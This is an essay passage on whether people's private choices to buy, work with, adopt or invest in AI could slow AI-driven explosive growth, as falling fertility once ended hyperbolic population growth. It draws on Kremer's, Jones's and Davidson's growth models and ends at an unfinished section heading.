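# Human choices as a brake on AI-driven growth

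## Growth feedback loops and what would count as a brake

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students forecast in *Science* that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026). But *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) also made a serious estimate of late 2026, give or take five and a half years. It used a formula that fit 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 with an average error of about 7 percent.

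The forecast failed because people chose to have fewer children in the decades for which the formula predicted ever faster growth. Population stayed close to the curve until about 1993. For the start of 2026, the formula gives about 200 billion people, while the United Nations estimate reported in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* (2026) is 8.3 billion.

Curves of this shape have since reappeared in forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for the grant-maker then known as Open Philanthropy, describes the old process as a feedback loop, in which output increases the inputs that produce it. More ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. In Davidson's account, the loop broke around 1880, because growing richer no longer led people to have more children. AI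 systems that could do people's work might restore the loop, with more ideas leading to more output, more output to more AI systems, and more AI systems to more ideas. An AI system doesn't take twenty years to raise, as a person does, and a company can run as many as it can pay for.

People still decide whether to buy what those systems make, work alongside them, install them or finance them. The question is whether these decisions, made separately and for private reasons, could weaken the new loop as decisions about family size weakened the old one. A brake is anything that weakens a feedback loop, and it is endogenous if the loop's own growth causes it. Smaller families were an endogenous brake because prosperity led people to have fewer children.

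### Constant, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so the amounts grow but the doubling time stays the same. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises with the level. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve, if extrapolated, reaches infinity at a finite date.

In the table, all three start at 100 and initially grow by about 2.5 percent a year. The hyperbolic column follows the formula 100 × 40 / (40 − *t*), where *t* is the year.

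| Year | Constant | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Hyperbolic growth rate at that moment, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 125 | 128 | 133 | 3.3% |
| 20 | 150 | 164 | 200 | 5% |
| 30 | 175 | 210 | 400 | 10% |
| 36 | 190 | 243 | 1,000 | 25% |
| 39 | 198 | 262 | 4,000 | 100% |
| 40 | 200 | 269 | no finite value | no finite value |

In the hyperbolic column, each doubling takes half of the remaining time, so the doublings take 20 years, then 10, then 5. The population formula behaves almost identically. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that it implies doubling times of about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

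The yearly increase is a fixed number under constant growth, proportional to the level *x* under exponential growth, and proportional to *x*² under hyperbolic growth. The square comes from the feedback. Von Foerster and his students supposed that people who can communicate also cooperate, so a larger population is better at removing hazards and each member does better. If the population doubles and each person adds to it at twice the rate, the yearly increase is four times as large.

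The three curves are hard to tell apart early on. In year 10 of the table, the highest figure is less than 7 percent above the lowest, about the size of the error in the 1960 fit. Since no real quantity becomes infinite, a good hyperbolic fit implies that something will eventually stop the growth, but it doesn't show what. The population data up to 1958 fitted a hyperbola very well and showed no sign of the coming fertility decline.

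A forecast can be alarming even if output never reaches infinity. Explosive growth means that world output grows by 30 percent a year or more, about ten times the recent rate. Output doubles in under three years at 30 percent growth, compared with 23 years at 3 percent. Growth in the hyperbolic column passes 30 percent in year 37, when its values are still quite modest. Davidson reports that growth in actual world output first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. A curve that his colleague David Roodman fitted to the long record reaches infinity by 2047.

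Most economists have read this history differently. Output per person in the richest countries has grown steadily at about 2 percent a year for roughly 150 years. In the expert survey that Davidson cites, every respondent thought it 90 percent likely that average growth per person up to 2100 would stay below 5 percent. But the survey did not mention AI or the earlier acceleration in growth, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson calls explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain.

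His argument depends on accumulable inputs, which are factors of production that people can increase by reinvesting output, such as machines or AI systems. If a factory owner keeps adding machines with the same number of workers, the workers soon have no time to run more of them, and the next machine adds little. Growth can accelerate only if the accumulable inputs together have increasing returns, so that doubling all of them more than doubles output. Before the fertility decline, those inputs included labor, because more output supported a larger population. Afterwards they were only machines and technology, which lacked increasing returns by themselves. AI that substituted very well for workers would in effect make labor accumulable again, because people could use output to buy more of it.

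### Where AI could close a loop

The most discussed case is the software loop, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how better systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces still better systems. It also notes that earlier technologies contributed to their own improvement, since better computer chips run better tools for designing chips. AI may differ in how much of the work it takes over. A design tool helps an engineer who still does the job, whereas an AI system that replaces people in one research task after another speeds up an ever larger part of the process.

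This loop could in principle run on a fixed stock of computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) holds computing power constant in its baseline model to see whether better algorithms alone would sustain an acceleration. It roughly estimates that the loop is still too weak for that, but is getting stronger.

In the hardware loop, AI helps design chips and run the factories that make them, and those chips run more and better AI. This loop is slower because people have to build a factory, equip it and connect it to power before it produces any useful chips.

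The widest loop runs through the whole economy. AI and machines produce output, and their owners reinvest part of it in more AI and machines. This loop also funds the other two. Cunningham and colleagues include it in their richer models, where higher output pays for more computing power and data, which relieves shortages that would otherwise hold research back.

All three loops pass through human decisions, but in different places.

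| Decision | Software loop | Hardware loop | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | Subscriptions and contracts that help pay for research | Orders for chips and computing time | Purchases of goods and services made with AI |
| Working | Researchers joining, staying at or leaving an AI company | Engineers and builders taking jobs at chip plants and data centers | Employees working with AI systems or refusing to |
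| Adopting | Research teams taking up AI tools | Chip makers trusting AI in design and production | Firms and households using AI for tasks people did |
| Investing | Computing budgets for research | Money for factories that earn nothing for years | Profits and savings going into AI instead of consumption |
| Permitting | Usually none for work inside a company | Sites, power and water for plants and data centers | Licenses in fields such as medicine and transport |
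| Delegating research | Letting AI choose, run and judge experiments | Letting AI choose which designs to build | Handing over research on drugs, materials and machines |

The columns differ most in who decides. Almost everyone takes part in the whole-economy loop as a customer or worker. The software loop depends directly on managers and researchers at a few companies, and the public affects it mainly through revenue.

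AI capability does not determine any of these decisions. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI could do as well as people, at equal cost, from research that companies have handed over to AI; slow adoption or regulation could keep humans employed in the first kind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that total AI cognitive labor grows more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labor, and infers a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Choices like those in the table partly determine how much of that labor goes into research and how quickly people act on the results.

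### Choices, laws, agreements and physical limits

A decentralized choice is a decision that people or firms make for their own reasons, without a law or an agreement to slow growth. For example, a family might pay extra for a human tutor, or a hospital might wait a year to buy a system because next year's will be cheaper.

Von Foerster and his students wanted a different sort of brake, a "peoplo-stat" that would control population and hold it at a chosen level. They suggested legislation, heavy taxes on families with more than two children, and the loss of tax deductions. They also mentioned space travel, but regretted that the travelers could not be let back in. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads the passage more loosely, as an expectation that social, biological or ecological limits would produce the regulator. That reading fits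 von Foerster's wider interest in self-organizing systems, but a government would have to impose most of the measures in the text.

A housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who had read the news coverage, came closer to predicting what happened. The historian Alan MacEachern found her letter of November 1960 in von Foerster's papers and describes it in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026). She wrote that overpopulation would soon cease to be a problem if women could have only the children they wished for, but that the law and half-safe birth control left them no real choice. She was proposing a decentralized brake. It fits that category a little less neatly because she thought the law would have to change before people could choose, but the new law would permit a choice rather than dictate it.

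It is easy to blur different kinds of limits on growth when writing about AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) correctly says that positive feedback does not imply runaway growth, but lists the possible limits together: compute, energy, data, hardware, the pace of experiments, human decisions and diminishing returns. Most of these are technical or physical, and they constrain everyone regardless of their views on AI, as an electricity shortage would. Human decisions differ in whom they bind. A law binds everyone in its territory for as long as a government enforces it, and an agreement between AI companies binds the companies that sign. A decentralized choice needs no organizer, binds only the person or firm that makes it, and cannot be repealed by any single authority.

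Real cases mix human choices with physical and legal limits. A firm may put off buying AI because power is expensive or because it fears a lawsuit, in which case its decision reflects a physical or legal limit. A rough way to separate these causes is to ask whether the firm would still hold back if power were cheap and the legal risk were gone.

Strikes and local votes are collective brakes, even when they apply to only one employer or one town. Participants act through organization and a common decision, which can bind people who would have chosen otherwise, such as a resident who voted for a data center that the town rejected. These actions still resemble decentralized choice in one respect, because participants usually want to protect their pay or water, or keep their electricity bills down, rather than slow world growth.

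### Three tests for a brake

A choice has to pass three tests before it can do to AI-driven growth what smaller families did to the older loop.

A human choice acts as a brake only if it weakens the feedback loop that drives growth. Readers who refuse novels written by AI reduce somebody's sales, but if investors keep paying for an AI company's computers, research there continues at the same speed. Choices about family size easily met this condition, because people were the input that the loop had to increase. The models of Cunningham and colleagues make the condition precise by multiplying the strengths of the steps within a loop, so weakening any one step weakens the whole loop. They add up loops that run side by side, so a choice that cuts one leaves the others running.

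The brake also has to strengthen as growth speeds up. If a tenth of all customers never buy anything made with AI, the market is a tenth smaller, and a loop that is accelerating strongly enough soon makes up the difference. The fertility decline did strengthen with growth, because people had fewer children as they became richer. The limited time people have for decisions might work in a similar way, since faster technological change leaves more decisions for each waking hour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this by imagining that the technological change of 1925 to 2025 took its usual century, but that everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The paper warns that people would decide badly under such pressure, which is different from growth slowing until they catch up. Decision time acts as a brake only where the next step needs a person's approval,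 and people in a hurry have a reason to hand that approval over to AI.

To act as a brake, a choice also has to hold when others choose differently. A couple with two children loses little if the neighbors have six. Large families do make up more of the population in time, but that takes generations, and meanwhile fertility has fallen so far that humanity in 2026 is probably below replacement for the first time, according to the abstract by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). Firms have much less freedom to differ from their competitors. A firm that refuses AI while a competitor uses it to cut prices may lose its customers within a few years, and its refusal then no longer slows growth. If one investor stays out, another can take the opportunity. Customers who want human work are in a stronger position than firms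 or investors because a firm that automates cannot make them buy, although a large enough price gap may change their minds.

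## How falling fertility ended accelerating growth

Crowding slows the growth of a fruit fly population in a milk bottle, because the flies compete for food and space. In their 1960 population forecast, von Foerster and colleagues assumed that crowding speeds up human population growth, because people can cooperate. Their fitted formula divides 179 billion by the number of years left until late 2026 (raised to the power 0.99, which changes little). With 100 years left, it gives about 1.9 billion people, roughly the true population in the mid-1920s.

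They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They expected people to be "squeezed to death" rather than starve, because technology had kept up with population growth for a hundred generations. As late as 1987, Stuart Umpleby published a piece in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

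The formula had no economics in it. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer derived nearly the same curve from a model of technology, land and people. He then extended the model to explain why the curve would end.

### From more people to more ideas

Kremer starts with output *Y*, which depends on technology *A*, the number of people *p* and the amount of land *T*:

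*Y* = *A* · *p*^α · *T*^(1−α)

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so each extra person on the same land adds less output than the one before. Kremer holds the amount of land fixed at 1, so income per person is *A* / *p*^(1−α). If α is two-thirds, doubling the population without any new technology cuts income per person by about a fifth.

The next assumption, from Thomas Malthus, is that population grows when income per person is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. If population adjusts quickly, income per person stays at that level and better technology only increases the population. With α at two-thirds, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 3 percent more people.

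The last step concerns ideas. Technology is nonrival, which means that one farmer's use of a better plow design doesn't prevent anyone else from using it. Inventing the plow costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a million. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast:

growth rate of *A* = *g* · *p*

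Here *g* is the research productivity of one person. Since population grows in proportion to technology, and technology grows in proportion to the number of people, the two steps combine into one:

growth rate of *p* = [*g* / (1−α)] · *p*

Population growth is therefore proportional to population, as in the 1960 forecast. Nobody in the model has to want growth or plan for it.

Kremer tested this on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990, divided into 37 periods. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more population growth a year, and population alone accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. The fitted line passes almost exactly through the origin, as the model requires.

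| Start of period | Population (billions) | Actual growth per year | Growth on Kremer's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 0.43 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 0.90 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1.63 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1930 | 1.99 | 1.08% | 1.04% |
| 1950 | 2.52 | 1.82% | 1.32% |
| 1960 | 3.02 | 2.02% | 1.58% |
| 1970 | 3.69 | 1.86% | 1.93% |
| 1980 | 4.45 | 1.81% | 2.33% |

The 92 percent somewhat overstates the fit. The regression gives a single decade of the twentieth century the same weight as hundreds of thousands of years of prehistory, although growth over a short period is much noisier. When Kremer weighted the periods by length, the coefficient barely changed, but the R-squared fell to 0.62.

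His second test compared regions that rising seas had separated around 10,000 BC: the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. By 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. Chance alone would produce that order one time in 24. The Old World had almost five people per square kilometer, while Australia had about one for every forty square kilometers. But the test covers only four regions, which also differed in climate, crops and animals, so it is only weak evidence for the model.

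### Why income outran population

People have become richer over the last two centuries, which the simple model rules out. Kremer's fuller version drops the assumption that population adjusts immediately and makes population growth a function of income, *n*(*y*). This growth is negative when people are very poor, rises as they escape hunger and disease, peaks at an income *y\**, and falls beyond that because richer parents have fewer children.

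Income must eventually pass *y\** because population growth has a limit. Suppose that limit is 2 percent a year, about the highest rate in Kremer's table, and that α is still two-thirds, so population has to grow three times as fast as technology to hold income per person steady. When technology improves by 0.1 percent a year, population has to grow by 0.3 percent, and income settles at the level that produces this growth. But a larger population improves technology faster. When technology improves by 0.5 percent a year, holding income steady takes population growth of 1.5 percent, which requires a higher income. At 1 percent, it takes population growth of 3 percent, which no income can produce. Population growth can then no longer hold income steady, so income rises and soon passes *y\**. Above that level, each rise in income lowers population growth, which makes income rise faster.

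Falling fertility explains why population stopped accelerating, but not why economic growth became steady. If the rate of technological progress is proportional to the number of people, it keeps rising as long as population grows. Kremer therefore also uses a research equation from the economist Charles Jones, in which each further percentage improvement gets harder as technology advances. Progress then settles at a fixed multiple of population growth. With Kremer's illustrative values the multiple is two, so population growth of 1 percent a year sustains technological progress of 2 percent. Davidson describes the result as a balance between a growing number of researchers and diminishing returns to their research. Over the last 80 years, the number of researchers has grown exponentially, while income per person has grown only at a steady rate.

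Parents' choices therefore play a smaller role in the equations than the usual summary implies. Even if parents had never chosen smaller families, and population had kept growing at its maximum of 2 percent a year, growth would have been exponential instead of hyperbolic. With the same illustrative values, technological progress would have settled at 4 percent a year. The loop was bound to reach a limit because people can only reproduce so fast. Smaller families determined how far below that limit growth settled, and whether it would continue at all. The precedent is weaker for AI in this respect. Chip factories and power supplies limit how fast AI systems can multiply, but there is no reason to expect that limit to be anywhere near 2 percent a year.

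### Eighty years between two dates

Davidson's date for the break, about 1880, seems hard to reconcile with the table above, in which world population growth peaks in the 1960s. Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026), in *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity*, found that a larger world population went with faster growth until the end of the 1940s. The relationship broke down in the 1950s, and from 1962 onward growth slowed consistently as population rose.

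Both dates are reasonable, because they refer to different groups of people. Birth rates fell first in the countries that were getting rich, and Bradshaw and colleagues likewise find that the poorest regions, which had the highest fertility, were the last to make this transition. Meanwhile, death rates were falling in the rest of the world, and total population more than doubled between 1875 and 1960. The earlier date is probably better for the ideas loop. Jones (2022) points out in *The End of Economic Growth?* that living standards depend on the population of the countries that create ideas, since ideas spread to everyone else. In 1880, those were mostly the countries where families had begun to shrink.

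This sort of brake can take hold in one group of countries while world population keeps accelerating. Falling fertility did so for about eighty years, so in 1960 the world total showed no sign of the coming slowdown. Growth in the 1960s was well above Kremer's line. If that line still held at 8.3 billion people, population would now be growing by more than 4 percent a year.

### Whether parents' choices did it

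The decline is a useful precedent only if private decisions caused it. Nature might have done it instead, or governments.

Bradshaw and colleagues treat the slowdown as an ecologist would treat one in any crowded species. Extending the downward trend, they project that population will peak at about 12 billion in the late 2060s or 2070s, and they estimate that only 2.5 billion people could live sustainably. The sustainability estimate concerns environmental damage, and whether it is right does not depend on what lowered birth rates. Their own regional results fit poorly with scarcity as the cause of lower birth rates. If dwindling resources had slowed growth, one would expect the poorest regions to slow first, but they slowed last. Kremer attributes the slowdown to higher income, and notes that earlier dips below the trend came from wars, epidemics and tyranny.

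Economists have mostly explained the link between income and fertility through the cost of children. Raising a child takes time, and parents give up more income to do it when wages are higher. Kremer cites this argument from Paul Schultz, along with one by Oded Galor and David Weil about women's time, since women did most of the child-rearing and their pay rose relative to men's. A richer family can also afford more children. This effect is stronger at low incomes, where a little more food and shelter makes another child possible, but the cost of time outweighs it later, as incomes rise.

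Gary Becker explained falling fertility as a trade-off between how many children parents have and how much they spend on educating each one. Galor and Weil's *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000) builds this trade-off into a model of all of economic history. In the model, technological progress raises the return to education because schooling helps people cope with change. Parents respond by having fewer children and educating them better, and the better-educated generation speeds up progress further. Technological progress therefore weakened the loop by slowing population growth, but also strengthened it by raising people's skills.

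*Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition* (Vogl 2020) offers some of the best evidence that changed circumstances mattered more than inherited taste or custom. Vogl uses records of mothers and daughters in 40 developing countries to compare how many siblings a woman had with how many children she had. In recent generations, women from large families have more children. Near the start of the fertility decline, the link was weak, and in many countries women from the largest families had the fewest children. Vogl argues that when skilled parents were still too poor to invest much in schooling, they had more children than their neighbors because they earned more. Their educated daughters faced different trade-offs, and family size fell fastest in the families that had been the most fertile.

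Other causes mix private choice with things that parents did not choose.

- **Child mortality.** When fewer children die, parents need fewer births to end up with the family they want. This explains much of the fall in births, but it can't by itself explain slower population growth, because the number of surviving children stays the same. At first, falling mortality made population grow faster.
- **Schooling and child labor laws.** Laws that sent children to school and kept them out of factories turned them from earners into an expense. Parents still decided how many to have, but legislators had changed the price. Laws were not always necessary, though. French families began to shrink in the late eighteenth century, about a hundred years before France made schooling compulsory in 1882.
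- **Norms and family rules.** Where custom made women marry late, as in much of early modern western Europe, births were already fewer than biology allowed. Such rules are the subject of Gobbi, Hannusch and Rossi (2026), in *Family Institutions and the Global Fertility Transition*. They can delay a response to rising income or amplify it, because couples also copy the families around them.
- **Contraception.** Better methods and legal access let couples have the number they wanted, as the letter from Wolfville had argued. Birth control explains why people could act on a wish for fewer children. It doesn't explain the wish.
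- **State coercion.** China limited many couples to one child from around 1980 to 2015, and enforced the limit with fines, forced abortions and sterilizations. Those births were not a matter of free choice. But in the figures that Jones cites from 2019, women in China had 1.7 children on average, compared with 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain, where no government imposed a limit.

The decline was also so widespread that no single law or government is likely to have caused it. In *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) looked at 48 mostly developing countries with 60 percent of the world's births. The number of children women had by age 30 fell in 46 of those countries between women born in the early 1950s and those born in the late 1980s. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region,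 religion, education, and city or countryside, and the number fell in every group.

The premise that human choices ended accelerating growth mostly holds. Couples chose to have fewer children, most of them without being ordered to. But there is little sign that they came to like children less, and none that they wanted to slow the economy. Growth changed the cost of children and their prospects, and laws, medicine and custom changed both further. By analogy, dislike of AI is neither necessary nor sufficient to slow AI-driven growth. A closer parallel would be a cost that rises for each buyer or worker as AI spreads.

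### How long the acceleration lasted

What the fertility decline ended is also disputed. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel has questioned whether growth accelerated continuously before the Industrial Revolution. Every account of economic history includes a jump at that point, but Kremer's also needs a gradual acceleration during the thousands of years before. A regression that includes the industrial era can fit well merely because growth jumped once, so in Garfinkel's view the informative data are from before about 1700, and they are very poor. He also doubts that institutions, culture and sources of energy mattered so little that a model can treat them as noise.

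David Roodman, whose long-run curve appears in Davidson's report, replied that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim, that the growth rate rises in exact proportion to the size of the economy. Any positive relationship between the two produces a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. In Roodman's estimate, a doubling of world output has raised its growth rate by a little under half. Garfinkel accepted this criticism. Roodman conceded that his model, when fitted only to data up to 1700, gave roughly a one-in-ten chance of output as high as that of 1820, and that growth may well have accelerated in separate episodes. They agreed more about the future than about the past. Garfinkel thinks that two great jumps, one with farming and one with industry, would by themselves suggest better than even odds of another.

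In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) checked whether one divided by population falls along a straight line over time, as it does when population follows a hyperbola. He found such a line only from about 1700 to 2000. Between 10,000 and 3000 BCE, growth was close to exponential, and so slow that population took about three thousand years to triple. Growth then accelerated gently until around 1693, when its speed roughly quadrupled. Yakovenko attributes the change to industry and fossil fuels.

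This is only partly a problem for Kremer. In the equation that Yakovenko fits to the period before 1700, the growth rate is a constant plus an amount proportional to population, so more people did mean faster growth. But the feedback was much weaker than it later became, and population would not have reached infinity until the year 3130. The data don't support a single loop of constant strength since the Stone Age. The evidence for a strong loop covers about three centuries, and coal and oil helped drive it for much of that time.

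Yakovenko also forecast how the hyperbola would end. He replaced the infinite value with a smooth peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. The peak already looks too low, because the United Nations estimate for the start of 2026 was 8.3 billion. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly below those of the United Nations, but his forecast is probably wrong on those figures too. The World Bank count was 8.062 billion in 2023, and at the recent pace of roughly 70 million more people a year, it would pass his peak in less than two and a half years. The United Nations expects the population to peak in the mid-2080s.

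Yakovenko's forecast missed even though his curve fitted three centuries of data very well. He chose the curve's shape by analogy with physics, and suggested that growth had to slow once the time it takes society to change became as short as a human life. Nothing in the curve represents parents, wages or schools. Von Foerster's fit had failed because it included no slowdown, and Yakovenko added one with an arbitrary shape.

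### A brake with no set point

Unlike von Foerster's "peoplo-stat", parents' decisions have no target level. Couples weigh the costs and pleasures of another child, and nothing in that choice moves average fertility toward the roughly 2.1 children per woman that keep a population constant.

Jones works out what happens to growth if average fertility stays below replacement. In his simplest model, people produce both goods and ideas, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to population, and population shrinks by a fixed percentage each year. If population falls by 1 percent a year forever, all the years people will ever live from now on add up to 100 years at today's population, so they produce only a finite amount of new knowledge. If income per person is growing by 1 percent a year at the start, it levels off at about 2.7 times today's figure, while the population gradually disappears.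 Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet.

The result is worse if ideas get harder to find. Jones cites estimates that each doubling of productivity makes the next proportional gain about eight times as hard. If the population keeps shrinking, income per person then levels off only 60 to 90 percent above today's, and technology gets halfway to its final level in roughly 85 to 133 years. A population that stopped shrinking, even at a small size, would avoid this because it would keep adding ideas indefinitely, though ever more slowly.

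A couple has no reason to have more children to sustain growth, since the ideas that a child might have would benefit mostly other people. Kremer observes that a country may likewise prefer to use inventions made elsewhere and let its citizens choose their family size. Jones also considers a social planner, an imaginary authority that sets family size for the good of all. Population and living standards can both grow forever if the planner takes over soon enough, but after too long a delay, even the planner's best policy can end in the Empty Planet.

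Jones offers this as a possibility worth studying, not as a forecast. Fertility might recover, for example if women's position in society improves, and Davidson's case for AI depends on it substituting for the missing researchers. But the model shows the private choices that turned accelerating growth into steady growth could go on to stop it, because people make them in response to their own costs, without observing the growth rate.

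### Whether large families bring growth back

The brake from low fertility might eventually weaken, because some people still have many children and children tend to resemble their parents. Collins and Page argue that it will in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*. Studies of twins and families in countries with low birth rates attribute about 20 to 40 percent of the differences in family size to genes. In one Danish generation, the 9 percent of people with four or more siblings had produced 15 percent of the births by the end of 1994.

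United Nations forecasters assume that fertility in rich countries will fluctuate around a long-term average. Collins and Page instead apply an equation that breeders use for inherited traits. Large families contribute more children, so on Collins and Page's assumptions about how family sizes vary, the average child comes from a family with one more child than the average woman has. Fertility rises each generation by that difference multiplied by the heritability, which they set at 0.3, so it rises by about 0.3 children per woman. By the end of the century, they project a world average of 2.21 children per woman instead of 1.82. Population reaches 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion and is still growing.

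Their equation is weak because it lets nothing else change fertility once a country has completed its demographic transition. Arenberg and colleagues object that it implies a constant rise in fertility in all such countries, which did not happen in developed countries over the past half-century. They also show that even strong inheritance doesn't guarantee population growth. In their model, women are of a high-fertility or a low-fertility type, and daughters usually take after their mothers. If high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each, and 80 percent of those daughters become high-fertility women, each high-fertility woman leaves only 0.96 high-fertility successors. A quarter of low-fertility women's daughters also become high-fertility women, but low-fertility women have only 0.33 daughters each, so the total population still shrinks by a little over 1 percent per generation.

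If 85 percent of the daughters in that example stayed instead of 80, the population would grow by about 4 percent per generation instead of shrinking. So the model shows that high-fertility groups don't have to win, but they still could. That depends on how many of their children leave and whether the groups keep having large families. In American surveys, the share of people who call themselves religious fell from 57 percent in 1988 to 43 percent in 2019. Family size fell by about a fifth between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s, among the religious and the nonreligious alike.

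Vogl measured the effect directly by comparing average fertility with what it would have been if every woman in the previous generation had had the same number of children. Where fertility has fallen below three children per woman, the extra weight of large families raises average fertility by about 4 percent on average, and the effect gets stronger as fertility declines. The effect is in the direction Collins and Page expect, but only about a third as large as theirs. Vogl's data come from developing countries, so the effect could be larger in places where fertility has been low for longer. If it is the same size there, a country with 1.5 children per woman would reach 1.56 in a generation.

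## When a brake stops acceleration and when it only delays it

A short equation shows how strong a brake has to be. Let *A* stand for the level of technology, starting at 1, and let it grow each year by

d*A*/d*t* = 0.03 · *A*²

Growth is 3 percent a year at the start, 6 percent once *A* has doubled and 30 percent once *A* reaches 10. The curve reaches infinity after 33 years. These numbers are only illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic.

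Now let some people refuse to take part, so that growth is multiplied by the share *s* who still do:

d*A*/d*t* = 0.03 · *s* · *A*²

If 30 percent refuse throughout, the curve reaches infinity after 48 years instead of 33. If 90 percent refuse, it takes 333 years. A constant refusal rate stretches the curve over a longer period without changing its shape. The last two rows of the table describe refusals that spread as technology advances.

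| Share taking part | Growth at the start | Year in which growth reaches 30% | Year of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3% | 30 | 33 |
| 70%, always | 2.1% | 44 | 48 |
| 10%, always | 0.3% | 330 | 333 |
| 1/√*A* | 3% | 60 | 67 |
| 1/*A* | 3% | never | never |

If the participating share is 1/√*A*, it halves each time *A* quadruples, and *A* still reaches infinity, but the brake delays this to year 67. If the share is 1/*A*, it halves each time *A* doubles. This exactly cancels the boost to growth from a higher *A*, so growth stays at 3 percent forever.

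The number of people who refuse on a given date is a poor guide to whether refusal will stop acceleration or only delay it. In year 60, only 10 percent of people still take part in the 1/√*A* economy, yet it is growing by 30 percent a year. In the 1/*A* economy, 17 percent still take part and growth is 3 percent. To stop acceleration, participation has to fall at least as fast as the feedback raises growth, so a slower fall is enough when the feedback is weaker. For the feedback that Roodman estimated in world output, participation would have to fall by just under a third each time output doubled.

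The fertility decline was more than strong enough to stop population growth from accelerating. Holding growth at its 1960 rate of 2 percent a year would have been enough, but the rate has fallen to about 0.8 percent, as Kremer's model predicts at higher incomes.

When the brake starts also matters. If the 1/*A* brake starts only once *A* has reached 10, growth stops accelerating but stays at 30 percent a year, which is still explosive.

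### When only some people hold back

Restraint is rarely equal across an economy. If 90 percent of an economy grows by 2 percent a year and 10 percent grows by 30 percent, the whole economy grows by 4.8 percent at first. After about nine years, the fast part becomes the larger one and overall growth reaches 16 percent, rising to 28 percent after 20 years. Even if the fast part starts at 1 percent of the economy, it becomes the larger part after 19 years.

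This seems to contradict the earlier example, in which a 90 percent refusal caused a delay of three hundred years, but the two examples make different assumptions about the people who go ahead. In the overtaking example, their economy grows by 30 percent a year however few they are. In the equation, growth depends on size, so a tenth of the economy on its own starts out growing at only 0.3 percent a year. Which calculation applies depends on whether the fast-growing part can sustain its growth without the rest.

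Forethought's openly speculative essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers this problem for countries. It concludes that even if bigger economies grow faster, a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, and would also have to keep others from copying its technology. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so if it went alone, the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. No country could make advanced computer chips by itself without a large short-term loss of output, because essential steps take place all over the world. By the same reasoning, a few enthusiastic firms that depend on everyone else for chips, power and materials are in a weaker position than their growth rate suggests.

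They may also depend on everyone else as customers. Suppose the fast part has to sell half of its output to the slow part. If the slow part spends a tenth of its income on those goods, it can keep buying that half for less than two and a half years. Even if it spent its entire income on them, it could do so for only about twelve years. After that, the fast part must slow down or sell a larger share of its output to its own members.

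*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which machines build more machines. The stock of machines can then grow rapidly even if consumer goods still require human labor, because the machine builders sell to each other. Consumers who refuse AI products don't directly stop this expansion, but they reduce what the machines can eventually be used for, and investors may take that into account.

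If the fast and slow parts need the same land or electricity, the fast part bids up the price, and people who own land or power plants get richer without using AI themselves. Forethought imagines American AI systems instructing workers in German factories. If several AI companies compete for the business, the factory owners might keep most of the gains. The slow part would then grow faster than 2 percent, but its owners wouldn't be slowing AI-driven growth, because they would be supplying the loop.

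Holding back can also fail because others supply what the abstainers withhold. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model AI that learns from data produced during ordinary work. Data from one task can help to automate similar tasks. If a chain of similarities connects all tasks, machines eventually take over all of them, including those that began with little data of their own. The model doesn't include workers who refuse to let their employers record them, but it suggests that such a refusal in one occupation would mostly delay automation. Data in the model also never depreciates, so firms lose none of the data they already have if collection pauses.

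### Saving less

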